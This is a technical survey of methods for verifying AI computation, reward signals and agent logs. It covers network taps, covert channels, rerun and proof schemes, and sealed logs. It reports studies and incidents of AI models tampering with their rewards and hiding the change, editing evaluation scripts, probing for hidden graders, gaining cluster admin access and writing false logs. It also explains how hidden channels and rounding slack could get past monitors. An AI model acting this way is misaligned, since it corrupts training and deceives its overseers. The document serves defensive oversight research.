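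The taps are useful only if all traffic passes through them. A second cable or a hidden radio transmitter would carry results out unrecorded. Guards and sensors must monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, how the cables run and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya doesn't expect tamper-evident seals to replace this monitoring in the foreseeable future.

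On the prover's servers, the aim is to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than blocking them completely. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of plain text every second, so the limit is much better at preventing model theft than at preventing short secret answers. The evaluation room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

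A sender can also hide messages in the recorded traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that evens out the timing of data packets and overwrites the parts of their headers a sender can choose freely. The replacement values come from random numbers that both parties help to generate. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

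This gateway sits between the data centre and the outside world, and makes it hard to get the results of a hidden computation out. It can't stop the computation itself. It also doesn't address a data centre that the prover never declared.

### Catching a cheat who wants to stay hidden

Blocking every possible violation by a state would be enormously expensive. Cankaya argues that a treaty needs less, because a state that signs one wants to keep any cheating secret. Cryptographers call such a party a *covert adversary*. It has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. A state that cheats repeatedly must escape detection every time, because the verifier needs to catch it only once.

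Suppose a fraction *f* of workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the violations with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For *f* = 1 percent and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Workloads checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | If 0.1% break the rules |
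|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of workloads doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a billion workloads as about a million. The checks also add up over time. A state that breaks the rules in one workload in 1,000 has a 26 percent chance of being caught on a day with 300 checks, and a 95 percent chance over ten such days.

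The same arithmetic makes slow proofs more useful. Cankaya calculates that 100 graphics processors running zkLLM could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Those 100 processors would be 0.05 percent of a fleet of 200,000. However, the proofs would cover an integer version of the model rather than the original.

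The formula assumes that the taps captured every workload and that each check is reliable. If the prover ran forbidden workloads on a machine with no tap, no number of checks would find them. If checks detect only half of the violations they examine, the 95 percent in the example falls to 78 percent. The checks are also less likely to catch rare violations, since 3,000 checks have only a 0.0003 percent chance of including one particular request out of a billion.

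False alarms are also a problem. If one honest workload in 10,000 fails its check because of a technical fault, 3,000 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheater could pass off real violations as faults if the verifier were too forgiving. The false alarm problem would be much worse if reruns never quite matched the original.

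### Why the same model gives different answers

Rounding complicates reruns as well as proofs. The result depends on the order of additions, which is affected by the software, the type of graphics processor and the number of requests handled together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different replies.

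A verifier can accept small differences or try to reproduce the original rounding exactly. TOPLOC takes the first approach. The machine running the model stores a compact fingerprint of the model's final internal values for every 32 tokens. The verifier feeds the finished text through the model, recalculates those values and accepts the result if they are close enough to the fingerprinted ones. This can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the verifier can process many tokens at once.

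In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used TOPLOC in training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Volunteers around the world supplied graphics processors that generated *rollouts*, the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster trained the model on them. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster. Because anyone could join, a volunteer might have tried to cheat by running a smaller model to save money.

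Making the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1 percent. The validators typically finished within a minute because they checked only random subsets of the submitted files. They rejected files that failed, and the system penalised and removed the machines that had sent them. The overhead was low, but we can't tell from a successful training run how many bad rollouts went unnoticed.

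TOPLOC's accuracy is in dispute. Jaghouar and colleagues say it reliably detects models with reduced precision, but Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models misses such small changes. The fingerprints do contain enough information to detect reduced precision. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate detector on the fingerprints for each setting, the detectors recognised 4-bit models after a few tokens.

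A fingerprint also can't show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest volunteer could write anything, run it through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked for replies that ended suspiciously early or contained too many tokens to which the correct model assigned a low probability. They assigned problems by a fixed rule so that volunteers couldn't choose easy ones. The only check they describe for rewards is that the reported values fell within set limits, so a false reward within those limits could pass.

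The training cluster and the validators had to be trustworthy. That requirement suits a company that checks outside contractors, but two rival states would need something like Cankaya's evaluation room.

### DiFR and the shared seed

DiFR checks the choice of tokens as well. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. Many systems then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total:

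zᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · gᵢ.

If the provider and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, or seed, they should choose the same token unless the top totals are so close that rounding changes which is highest. Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.02 for "big", 9.01 for "large" and 6.50 for "small". If the provider chose "large", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 2.52 for "small" would be suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

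In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly on re-execution. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1 percent, DiFR separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds no work for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling method.

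Pooling results from different kinds of graphics processor made detection less reliable. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. Using the same hardware and software on both sides solved this.

A customer deciding whether to change providers can tolerate a 1 percent false-alarm rate. In a treaty with 3,000 checks, the same rate would mean about 30 false alarms, so the verifier would need longer samples and a stricter threshold.

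Tolerance for rounding differences also leaves room for hidden messages. If rounding could explain either of two tokens, a dishonest operator can choose between them to send one secret bit. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a measurement that puts an upper limit on this leak but doesn't prevent it. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less secret information the token can carry.

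### Reproducing every bit

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of these differences aren't random. In his tests, two runs matched bit for bit if they used the same type of processor, software, number format, division of work between chips, and batch size (the number of requests handled together). The exceptions were certain programs for compressed models that add the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

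Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so an operator would need to record one more whole number each time the model runs. Given this information, Cankaya's software used an ordinary processor to reproduce calculations from four types of Nvidia processor bit for bit, including a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced matrix multiplications exactly for three generations of Nvidia chips.

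Exact matching makes it much harder for a cheat to explain away a mismatch. It can also expose an operator who secretly adds requests to a batch, since this usually changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size didn't change the numbers the model computed while processing the prompt, so an extra request would leave no trace in them. The software is also a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed.

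### Rerunning training

Checking training by repeating parts of it is an older idea. Proof-of-learning, published in 2021, had trainers save copies of the weights during training. A verifier then reran the stretches in which the weights had changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually. In 2023, a group that included some of the original researchers showed that practical attacks could spoof it. Arun and colleagues conclude that such methods lack rigorous guarantees and may suit only low-value tasks. A forger who can predict which stretches will be checked also knows where to be careful, and random sampling avoids this problem.

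Verde, developed at the company Gensyn, gives a firmer guarantee. A client pays two or more providers to run the same job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

In a training run of 8,000 steps, for example, each provider saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends their hashes to the referee. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers rerun those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, narrowing it to 20 steps, then repeat the process to reach a single step. They rerun only about 5 percent of the run in total. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree.

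Re-execution works only if honest providers get identical results, so Gensyn wrote software that fixes the order of additions on every machine. The software made inference 58 percent slower and training 67 percent slower for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100 processor. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 126 percent longer. On an older T4 card, training the smaller model took 374 percent longer. Paying a second provider then doubles the cost, though the total on an A100 is still far below that of published proofs.

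The software worked only on single processors with 32-bit numbers, while large training runs use thousands of processors and usually lower precision. Verde also fails if all the providers collude, because the referee then accepts a wrong result. This is a serious weakness if they all answer to the same government.

### What re-execution withstands

If an outside attacker swaps the model or alters its replies before they reach the tap, a random check can find the mismatch. But the prover must keep the plaintext of its traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it, and that archive is an attractive target for thieves.

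A dishonest operator must commit to its traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will check. Possessing the server helps an operator attack an enclave, but it doesn't help it forge this evidence, provided the guards protect the taps. The operator's best options are to use an undeclared data centre, find a channel that avoids the taps, or disguise a forbidden use as a permitted one. Rerunning a disguised job would reproduce the committed traffic perfectly, so the inspection software would have to recognise the job's purpose.

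An adversarial model that controls the reporting machine can write a false manifest or activity log, but it can't change the hashes that the taps have already sent. The taps act as a second writer, recording the same events from outside the agent's harness. If the verifier samples a misreported job, rerunning it on other computers will expose the false report. To prevent this, the model would have to compromise taps that run no software, or several differently built computers behind an air gap.

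However, a rerun, like a proof, will pass a model that deceives people while running its approved weights. The inspection software may also be an AI model, and Cankaya warns that it must resist instructions planted in the text it reads.

The covert-adversary argument is also weaker for a model than for a state. A state usually needs many forbidden computations to gain much, and it risks losing a treaty if caught. A model may need only one harmful action, which random checks would probably miss or else detect only afterwards. The prospect of discovery deters only a model whose choices depend on what would happen to it later.

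## How far can the reward signal be protected?

A false reward changes the model itself, because the training software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well, whereas a false log entry misleads the people who read it. One wrong score does little harm, but a consistent error can ruin a model overnight, as happened at OpenAI in 2019 when a bug flipped the sign of the reward.

### From output to weight update

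A grader, which may be a test program or a reward model, scores an output. The score then goes to the training cluster, often over a network, where the optimiser, the part of the training software that changes the weights, uses it to calculate the update. Any of these stages can fail while the others work normally. Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty verifiers that each corrupt just one stage.

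| Stage | What someone could falsify | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Swap one output for another, or give the grader a false picture of the result | The operator, or a model that controls its own workspace |
| Grader or reward model | Edit the grading code, or use a cheaper or altered reward model | The operator, or a model that can write to the grader's files |
| Score | Replace the number after the grader has computed it | Anyone who controls the grader's machine |
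| Transport | Alter a score, send an old one again, or attach it to the wrong output | An outside attacker on the network, or the operator |
| Optimiser | Reverse, ignore or reweight the scores | The operator, or a model that can edit the training code |

The dishonest operator may be a company that sells reward scores and wants to save on computing, or a developer that wants to hide from a regulator which behaviour it rewarded. A developer has little reason to falsify scores in its own training, so internally it should worry more about intruders and the model it is training.

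Some of these attacks use only genuine scores. Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common training method subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score, then pushes the model towards the first answer with a strength of 0.75 and away from each of the others with a strength of 0.25. If an intruder swaps the first two scores, training pushes the model towards the second answer instead. If the grader signed only the scores, every signature is still valid.

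To expose the swap, the grader has to sign each score together with a hash of the answer. The signature also has to cover a number that the trainer uses only once, or an intruder could resend an old score for the same answer, perhaps from an earlier version of the grader. These measures work against someone on the network, but not against an adversary who controls the grader.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

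*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent improperly influencing the process that produces its reward. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains this program. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone but gives it false information about the world. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

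The definition excludes an agent that exploits a badly designed reward without interfering with it. It also depends on the designers' assumptions, such as that the agent won't edit the reward program. The agent tampers with the program if it causes one of those assumptions to fail.

Cryptography helps much less with input tampering than with changes to the program. A camera could sign every picture it takes, and the signatures would be valid even if the agent put a photograph in front of the lens.

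Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = *d* · (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* · (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are *d* = 1 and *r* = −1. The program starts with these values swapped and corrects them if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square.

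Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. With the intended settings, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering only the diamond. If it sets both *d* and *r* to 1 and delivers everything, it earns 3, so an agent that simply maximises its reward will tamper with the settings.

Their remedy, *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for reward function), changes what the agent maximises. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the settings of the reward function at that time. An ordinary agent making a choice at time k tries to maximise the sum over later times of

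R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

while a current-RF agent tries to maximise the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The second agent scores the whole future using the settings in force when it chooses. It can't raise its total by changing the settings later, because the total doesn't depend on later settings.

But such an agent may protect its current settings from correction. In the grid, it starts with settings that favour rocks. If it predicts that the user's correction will make it work against rocks later, it will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent plan as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. The agent then has no incentive to avoid the user or flip the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

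The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice.

One solution to input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera still believes that there is no diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are encoded in the internal state of a large neural network.

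Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to change the agent's incentives so that it has no reason to tamper and should leave the reward alone however capable it becomes.

The evidence for the remedy comes from toy problems. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports that an ordinary agent in a similar grid soon learned to change its reward function. It collected more reward than the current-RF agent but was much worse at gathering diamonds, so comparing the two by reward alone would have favored the wrong agent.

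It is less clear how to apply the remedy to language models. It suits an agent that plans by consulting its reward function, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model usually reinforces whichever attempts scored well. Everitt and colleagues say that algorithms without explicit planning may be harder to convert. A trainer can get a similar effect by scoring each attempt with a copy of the grader fixed before the attempt began. Editing the working copy then doesn't raise the score, so training doesn't reinforce it. But the trainer still has to keep the fixed copy out of the model's reach, which is the security problem the remedy was meant to avoid.

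### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

When Everitt and colleagues wrote, most AI systems weren't capable of serious tampering. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gave what the company calls the first demonstration that a language model could progress from milder forms of cheating to such tampering.

The researchers trained a model in a series of settings that each rewarded some kind of dishonesty. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. In a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. Finally, they tested the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it had access to a version of its own training code, including the reward.

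The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also hid the change. A control model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. If its true rate had been as high as three in 100,000, the probability of seeing no attempts would have been only about 5 percent, so chance can't explain the difference between the models.

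Training the model not to flatter made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate.

A reinforcement learning run can include a million attempts, and at a rate of one in 730, about 1,400 of them would involve tampering. Those attempts would also receive very high rewards, so training would tend to make tampering more common. Anthropic's rate couldn't grow this way because the last setting wasn't part of the training.

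Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that models can behave this way but leaves open whether they would do so under natural conditions.

### Locking the evaluator

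*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that nobody had trained or told to cheat. Each agent had to improve a small machine learning system and could edit any file in its workspace, including the script that calculated its score. The workspace also held the test data, which an agent could use during training to inflate its score.

The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The agents were two language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with 7 billion. To find out what each protection could stop, Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that always tried to edit the evaluation script and read the test data.

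| Protection | Scripted attack altered the score | Scripted attack used test data | Unscripted agents altered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score computed with an untouched outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Editing the evaluation script is reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, despite the benchmark's name. The unscripted agents edited the script in half of their episodes and never read the test data. Each protection stopped only the attack it was designed for.

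For the 50 percent figure, Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whether it was deliberate or just clumsy. The changes tended to raise the reported score above the true one, but that doesn't establish what the agents were trying to do. The figure also pools two kinds of agent in equal numbers, so it would be the same if one kind edited the script every time and the other never did. The models are also small and old, so their rate is weak evidence about current ones.

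The absence of test-data reads is also uncertain, because the logging can miss files that an agent opens through a separate program.

Using the outside copy raised the median running time by about 25 to 31 percent. With a control agent that made no changes, both protections together added only about 2 percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to the real agents making more changes and triggering more rounds of evaluation. Locking itself therefore seems to add little running time.

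The protection relies more on separation than on cryptography. A hash of the evaluation script shows whether an agent edited it, but the reliable score comes from running a copy that the agent can't reach. A difference between that score and the one from the script the agent can reach is weaker evidence of tampering than a changed hash. With the control agent and no protection, the two scores differed in 11 of 240 episodes without any tampering.

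Atinafu and Cohen didn't test agents that break out of their workspace through flaws in the operating system, which a capable model may be able to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a normal training run, not designed to encourage dishonesty, in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. An agent has to find the grader before it can alter it, though searching alone isn't tampering. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July 2026 incident spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. The agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

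Locking therefore defends well against a model that edits whatever files it can easily reach. How well it works against a stronger model depends on how well the developer has isolated the machine that holds the protected copy. It does not protect against a dishonest operator, who controls both copies.

### A proof for every score

VRMaaS, Liao and colleagues' system for companies that sell reward scores, deals with that dishonest operator. The provider returns the score with a package of evidence that an auditor can check without seeing the reward model's full weights. The package ties together:

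- a request number, which is a hash of the service, the customer, the prompt, the response, a one-time number and the applicable policy
- the score
- a proof of the reward model's calculation, with its steps in a fixed order
- a commitment to the reward model's weights, and evidence that the calculation used those weights
- identifiers for the numerical settings and the checking software

The provider can't reuse the package for another response, because the request number would no longer match. If it runs a cheaper model, the weights won't match the commitment. The numerical settings matter because a provider could also save money by rounding more coarsely. The whole package also has its own hash.

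The proof combines sumcheck and lookup arguments with commitments to the weights, much as proofs for ordinary language models do. The contribution is the list of things the auditor checks along with the proof.

A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all six substitutions that Liao and colleagues' generic proof missed, including reordered steps and an old result sent again. The generic proof did detect a changed score and a damaged proof. This comparison used two tiny models, one with a single layer and one with two. In the full system, 13 kinds of attack failed in each of three settings, and the unaltered package passed.

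These tests mainly confirm that the checks work as designed. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that a generic proof could include the same details. The comparison is still a useful warning to customers, who might reasonably assume that a "verified" score belongs to their own request.

Like most such systems, VRMaaS proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, with 200 pairs of responses in each of twelve settings. The whole-number and ordinary versions gave the same response the higher score in 93.5 to 99 percent of pairs. Agreement was lower for long texts, falling from 98 percent at 128 tokens to 93.5 percent at 1,024 for the smallest model.

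The scores changed more than one would expect from these percentages. For the largest model at 1,024 tokens, the whole-number version's scores differed from the ordinary model's by an average of 2.3 points. In one pair, the ordinary model scored the responses 29.0 and 30.5, while the whole-number version scored them 37.8 and 35.6. By the researchers' own thresholds, this setting needs finer numerical precision.

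Many training methods use the size of a score as well as the ranking, so a developer who switched to the proved version would train on a somewhat different reward.

### What the proof of a score misses

The VRMaaS proof starts after software has divided the text into tokens and looked up a list of numbers for each token. It therefore shows that the committed model produced the score from some set of starting numbers, but not that those numbers came from the response named in the request.

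This gap is serious because one purpose of the package is to stop a provider from scoring the wrong text. It seems possible to close, though. Solberg's Sable, for instance, works back to the prompt.

The optional check on a blockchain covers even less. Liao and colleagues expect some customers to pay for work automatically through a contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when certain conditions hold. The contract receives a 164-byte proof, and checking it takes about 217,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The proof covers only selected parts of the calculation and the details supplied with it. A contract that relied on this proof alone could accept a score that a full audit would reject, so the researchers say important decisions need the auditor's result too.

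With each request, auditors also see some values calculated from the weights. A provider that wanted to hide these values too would need a different kind of commitment.

VRMaaS defends against the provider and anyone who handles the package on its way to the customer. An adversarial model that broke into the provider's server also couldn't prove a score that the committed reward model hadn't produced. It might do better to attack the trainer's software, which decides whether to accept the proof. It could also write responses that the genuine reward model overrates, and the proofs would still be valid.

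### A million scores

Liao and colleagues measured proving times on a single machine with a 192-core processor and one A100 graphics processor. Each time is for one score and is based on one to five runs. The last column shows how long the same machine would take to prove a million scores one after another.

| Reward model and length of text | Time to prove one score | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
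| 1 billion parameters, 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | 1.6 years |
| 1 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds | 3.0 years |
| 3 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds | 3.9 years |
| 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | 6.5 years |

A training run with 1,000 steps and 1,000 scored responses per step would need a million scores. A provider would need about 580 to 2,400 such machines to prove them all in a day, assuming the work divides perfectly. Checking is faster, at 1.94 to 5.11 seconds per score, but an auditor with one machine would still need three to nine weeks to check them all.

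Most of the proving time, 155 of the 206 seconds for the largest model, goes into showing that the calculation used the committed weights. Liao and colleagues have already cut this from 3,802 seconds in an earlier version to 198 seconds at 8 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, although the two versions ran under somewhat different conditions. Further reductions may be possible, but the provider has to redo this work for every request.

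The researchers therefore propose the system for audits, payments and governance, where people can wait for a proof. The customer receives the score immediately and treats it as provisional. Decisions such as releasing a payment are made only after the proof arrives.

Random sampling greatly reduces the work here too. In about two to seven days, the test machine could prove 3,000 randomly chosen scores, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that falsifies one score in 1,000.

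A weight update is harder to treat as provisional than a payment. By the time a proof fails, the optimiser may have used the false score and thousands of later scores for outputs from the model it changed. The developer would have to return to weights saved before the first known false score and repeat the training from there. Because a sample of checked scores would probably miss the first false one, the developer might have to go back even further.

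### Links without a published tool

Developers can already check parts of the path before the grader. For example, the methods INTELLECT-2's organisers used on volunteers' rollouts help to show that the right model produced an output. The grader can then run on a separate machine, and VRMaaS can prove most of a reward model's calculation. Much less protection is available at the two ends of the path, where the grader gets its information about the world and where the optimiser uses the score.

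No cryptographic proof can show that the information given to the grader was true. This hardly matters for a written answer, since the text is all there is to grade. But an agent that repairs a server or controls a robot is graded on reports from tools and sensors, which it may be able to influence. A second, independent sensor can help, although the agent may be able to influence that one too.

Protecting the score on its way to the optimiser shouldn't require new cryptography. The trainer can check a signature, a hash of the output and a one-time number before it uses the score. VRMaaS provides stronger forms of this evidence, but Liao and colleagues tested it with an auditor and a blockchain contract as the recipients, not with training software that refuses scores without valid evidence.

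The largest gap in protection is the weight update. Some tools check how a model learns from data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that connect fine-tuning to the origin of the training data, and *OVIG* (2026) verifies training through gradients, the quantities that determine how each weight changes. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model keeps generating new training data, and each update depends on that data's scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan for proving large training runs doesn't cover reinforcement learning yet. No published system appears to prove both that a reward is genuine and that the optimiser applied it correctly.

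Rerunning a training step can partly fill this gap. If an auditor has the saved weights, the outputs and the recorded scores, a rerun will show whether the update follows from them. Without the rerun, a developer could show a regulator a valid proof for every score and still reverse the scores' signs inside the optimiser. But a rerun based on falsified scores will reproduce the false update, so the auditor also needs evidence for the scores.

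## Can a sealed log be trusted to be complete and true?

Logs have the same weakness as reward scores, because a signature is as valid on a false entry as on a true one. Companies and researchers who build tamper-evident logs offer them as audit trails for AI agents. Critics reply that a seal, meaning a hash chain or a signature, proves only that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it. The seal is still valid if the harness left something out.

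Many builders of sealed logs don't claim that their logs are complete and true. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal" and gives no guarantee about entries written after an intruder takes over the machine. Brömme aims only to let investigators distinguish unchanged records from changed ones.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for every tool call, then compares the receipts with the model's answer. The comparison reveals calls the model invented, which have no receipt, and calls it left out of its answer, which do. This works against a model that misreports what its tools did. But the same software makes the calls and signs the receipts, so a dishonest operator can alter it to make calls without signing receipts or logging them.

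The dispute is therefore about how far to trust whoever writes the log. In *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) object that "the record is produced by the suspects".

### What harnesses record in practice

Dai and colleagues first examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. An AI model made these judgements and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found that none passed. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one.

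The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was predictable because the harness hashes whatever it writes, but an auditor who relied on the chain would have accepted all the false records.

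SWE-agent drops some of the model's replies, so it produced incomplete records even when nobody interfered. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record whether it was one of the 33.

### Can a careful reader find the changes?

In the main test, the five harnesses worked on fourteen programming tasks, with at most seven minutes for each. Dai and colleagues made the 115 altered logs that fooled most of the human panels by removing, changing or adding one item in a copy of each record. They showed a strong AI model the originals and altered copies side by side, and used the alterations only once the model could pick out the altered copies no better than chance. The results therefore apply to careful tampering. Each reader then judged one copy at a time without knowing whether it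 was altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 percent detection rate is less impressive because Gemini also flags many clean records. At these rates, if an auditor had 10,000 records and 100 were altered, Gemini would flag 85 of the altered records and about 4,160 clean ones, so only 2 percent of its warnings would be right. Claude would flag 49 altered records and 495 clean ones, so 9 percent of its warnings would be right.

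Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and DeepSeek flagged 8. But Claude also flagged 5 of 13 faithful records, and DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14. Newer models may be better at spotting slips, but an orderly record with one message missing may contain no sign of the omission.

The records still helped the models identify the software fault. The models named it correctly in 74 to 91 percent of runs with the records, and in at most 17 percent with only the final code. An accurate log helps people find out what went wrong, but reading it carefully is a poor way to establish that it is accurate.

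### A second writer

Dai and colleagues had a second writer keep its own record from outside the harness, at two points that a harness can't avoid. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed on the machine.

A short program checked this ledger and the harness's log for replies that appeared in one but not the other. If the ledger contains replies A, B and C, and the log contains A, C and D, the harness has omitted B and invented D. The comparison reveals both changes even if the log looks plausible.

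For the strictest test, the researchers fixed their rules before running three of the harnesses with a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing messages in 15 of the clean records, but those messages really were missing, because SWE-agent had dropped calls. Zero false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 percent.

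The rules also need adjusting to each log format. On an earlier set, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these errors occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. After the researchers added more exceptions, the comparison flagged one. A company with an unfamiliar harness will probably need to make similar adjustments.

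Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison against a model that had the rules and the ledger and tried to insert undetected falsehoods. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the record, and all passed because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. The researchers then changed one line of code so that each ledger entry could support only one log entry. In the second round, this version caught all 50 attempts but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

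A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The half of the ledger that records model traffic therefore contained the false result. The other half held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

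All these tests assume that the operator is honest, because an operator that controls the ledger could rewrite it. If an outside model provider keeps its own copies of the traffic, an auditor can compare the ledger with them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This comparison protects a customer's auditor when one company supplies the model and another runs the agent. If an AI developer runs agents on its own model, it is both operator and provider, so its copies add no independent evidence.

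### Two histories, one log

Dai and colleagues' results come from a few harnesses and short tasks. Zhao gives a general argument that sealing alone can't show that a log is complete, with the example of a firm whose signed log lists three emails while its mail gateway shows four.

The firm says that "a person approves every external email". That is too vague to check, so Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before each one was sent, a person must have approved a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent signs its own log, a separate authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The auditor also decides in advance what evidence would support or contradict the claim.

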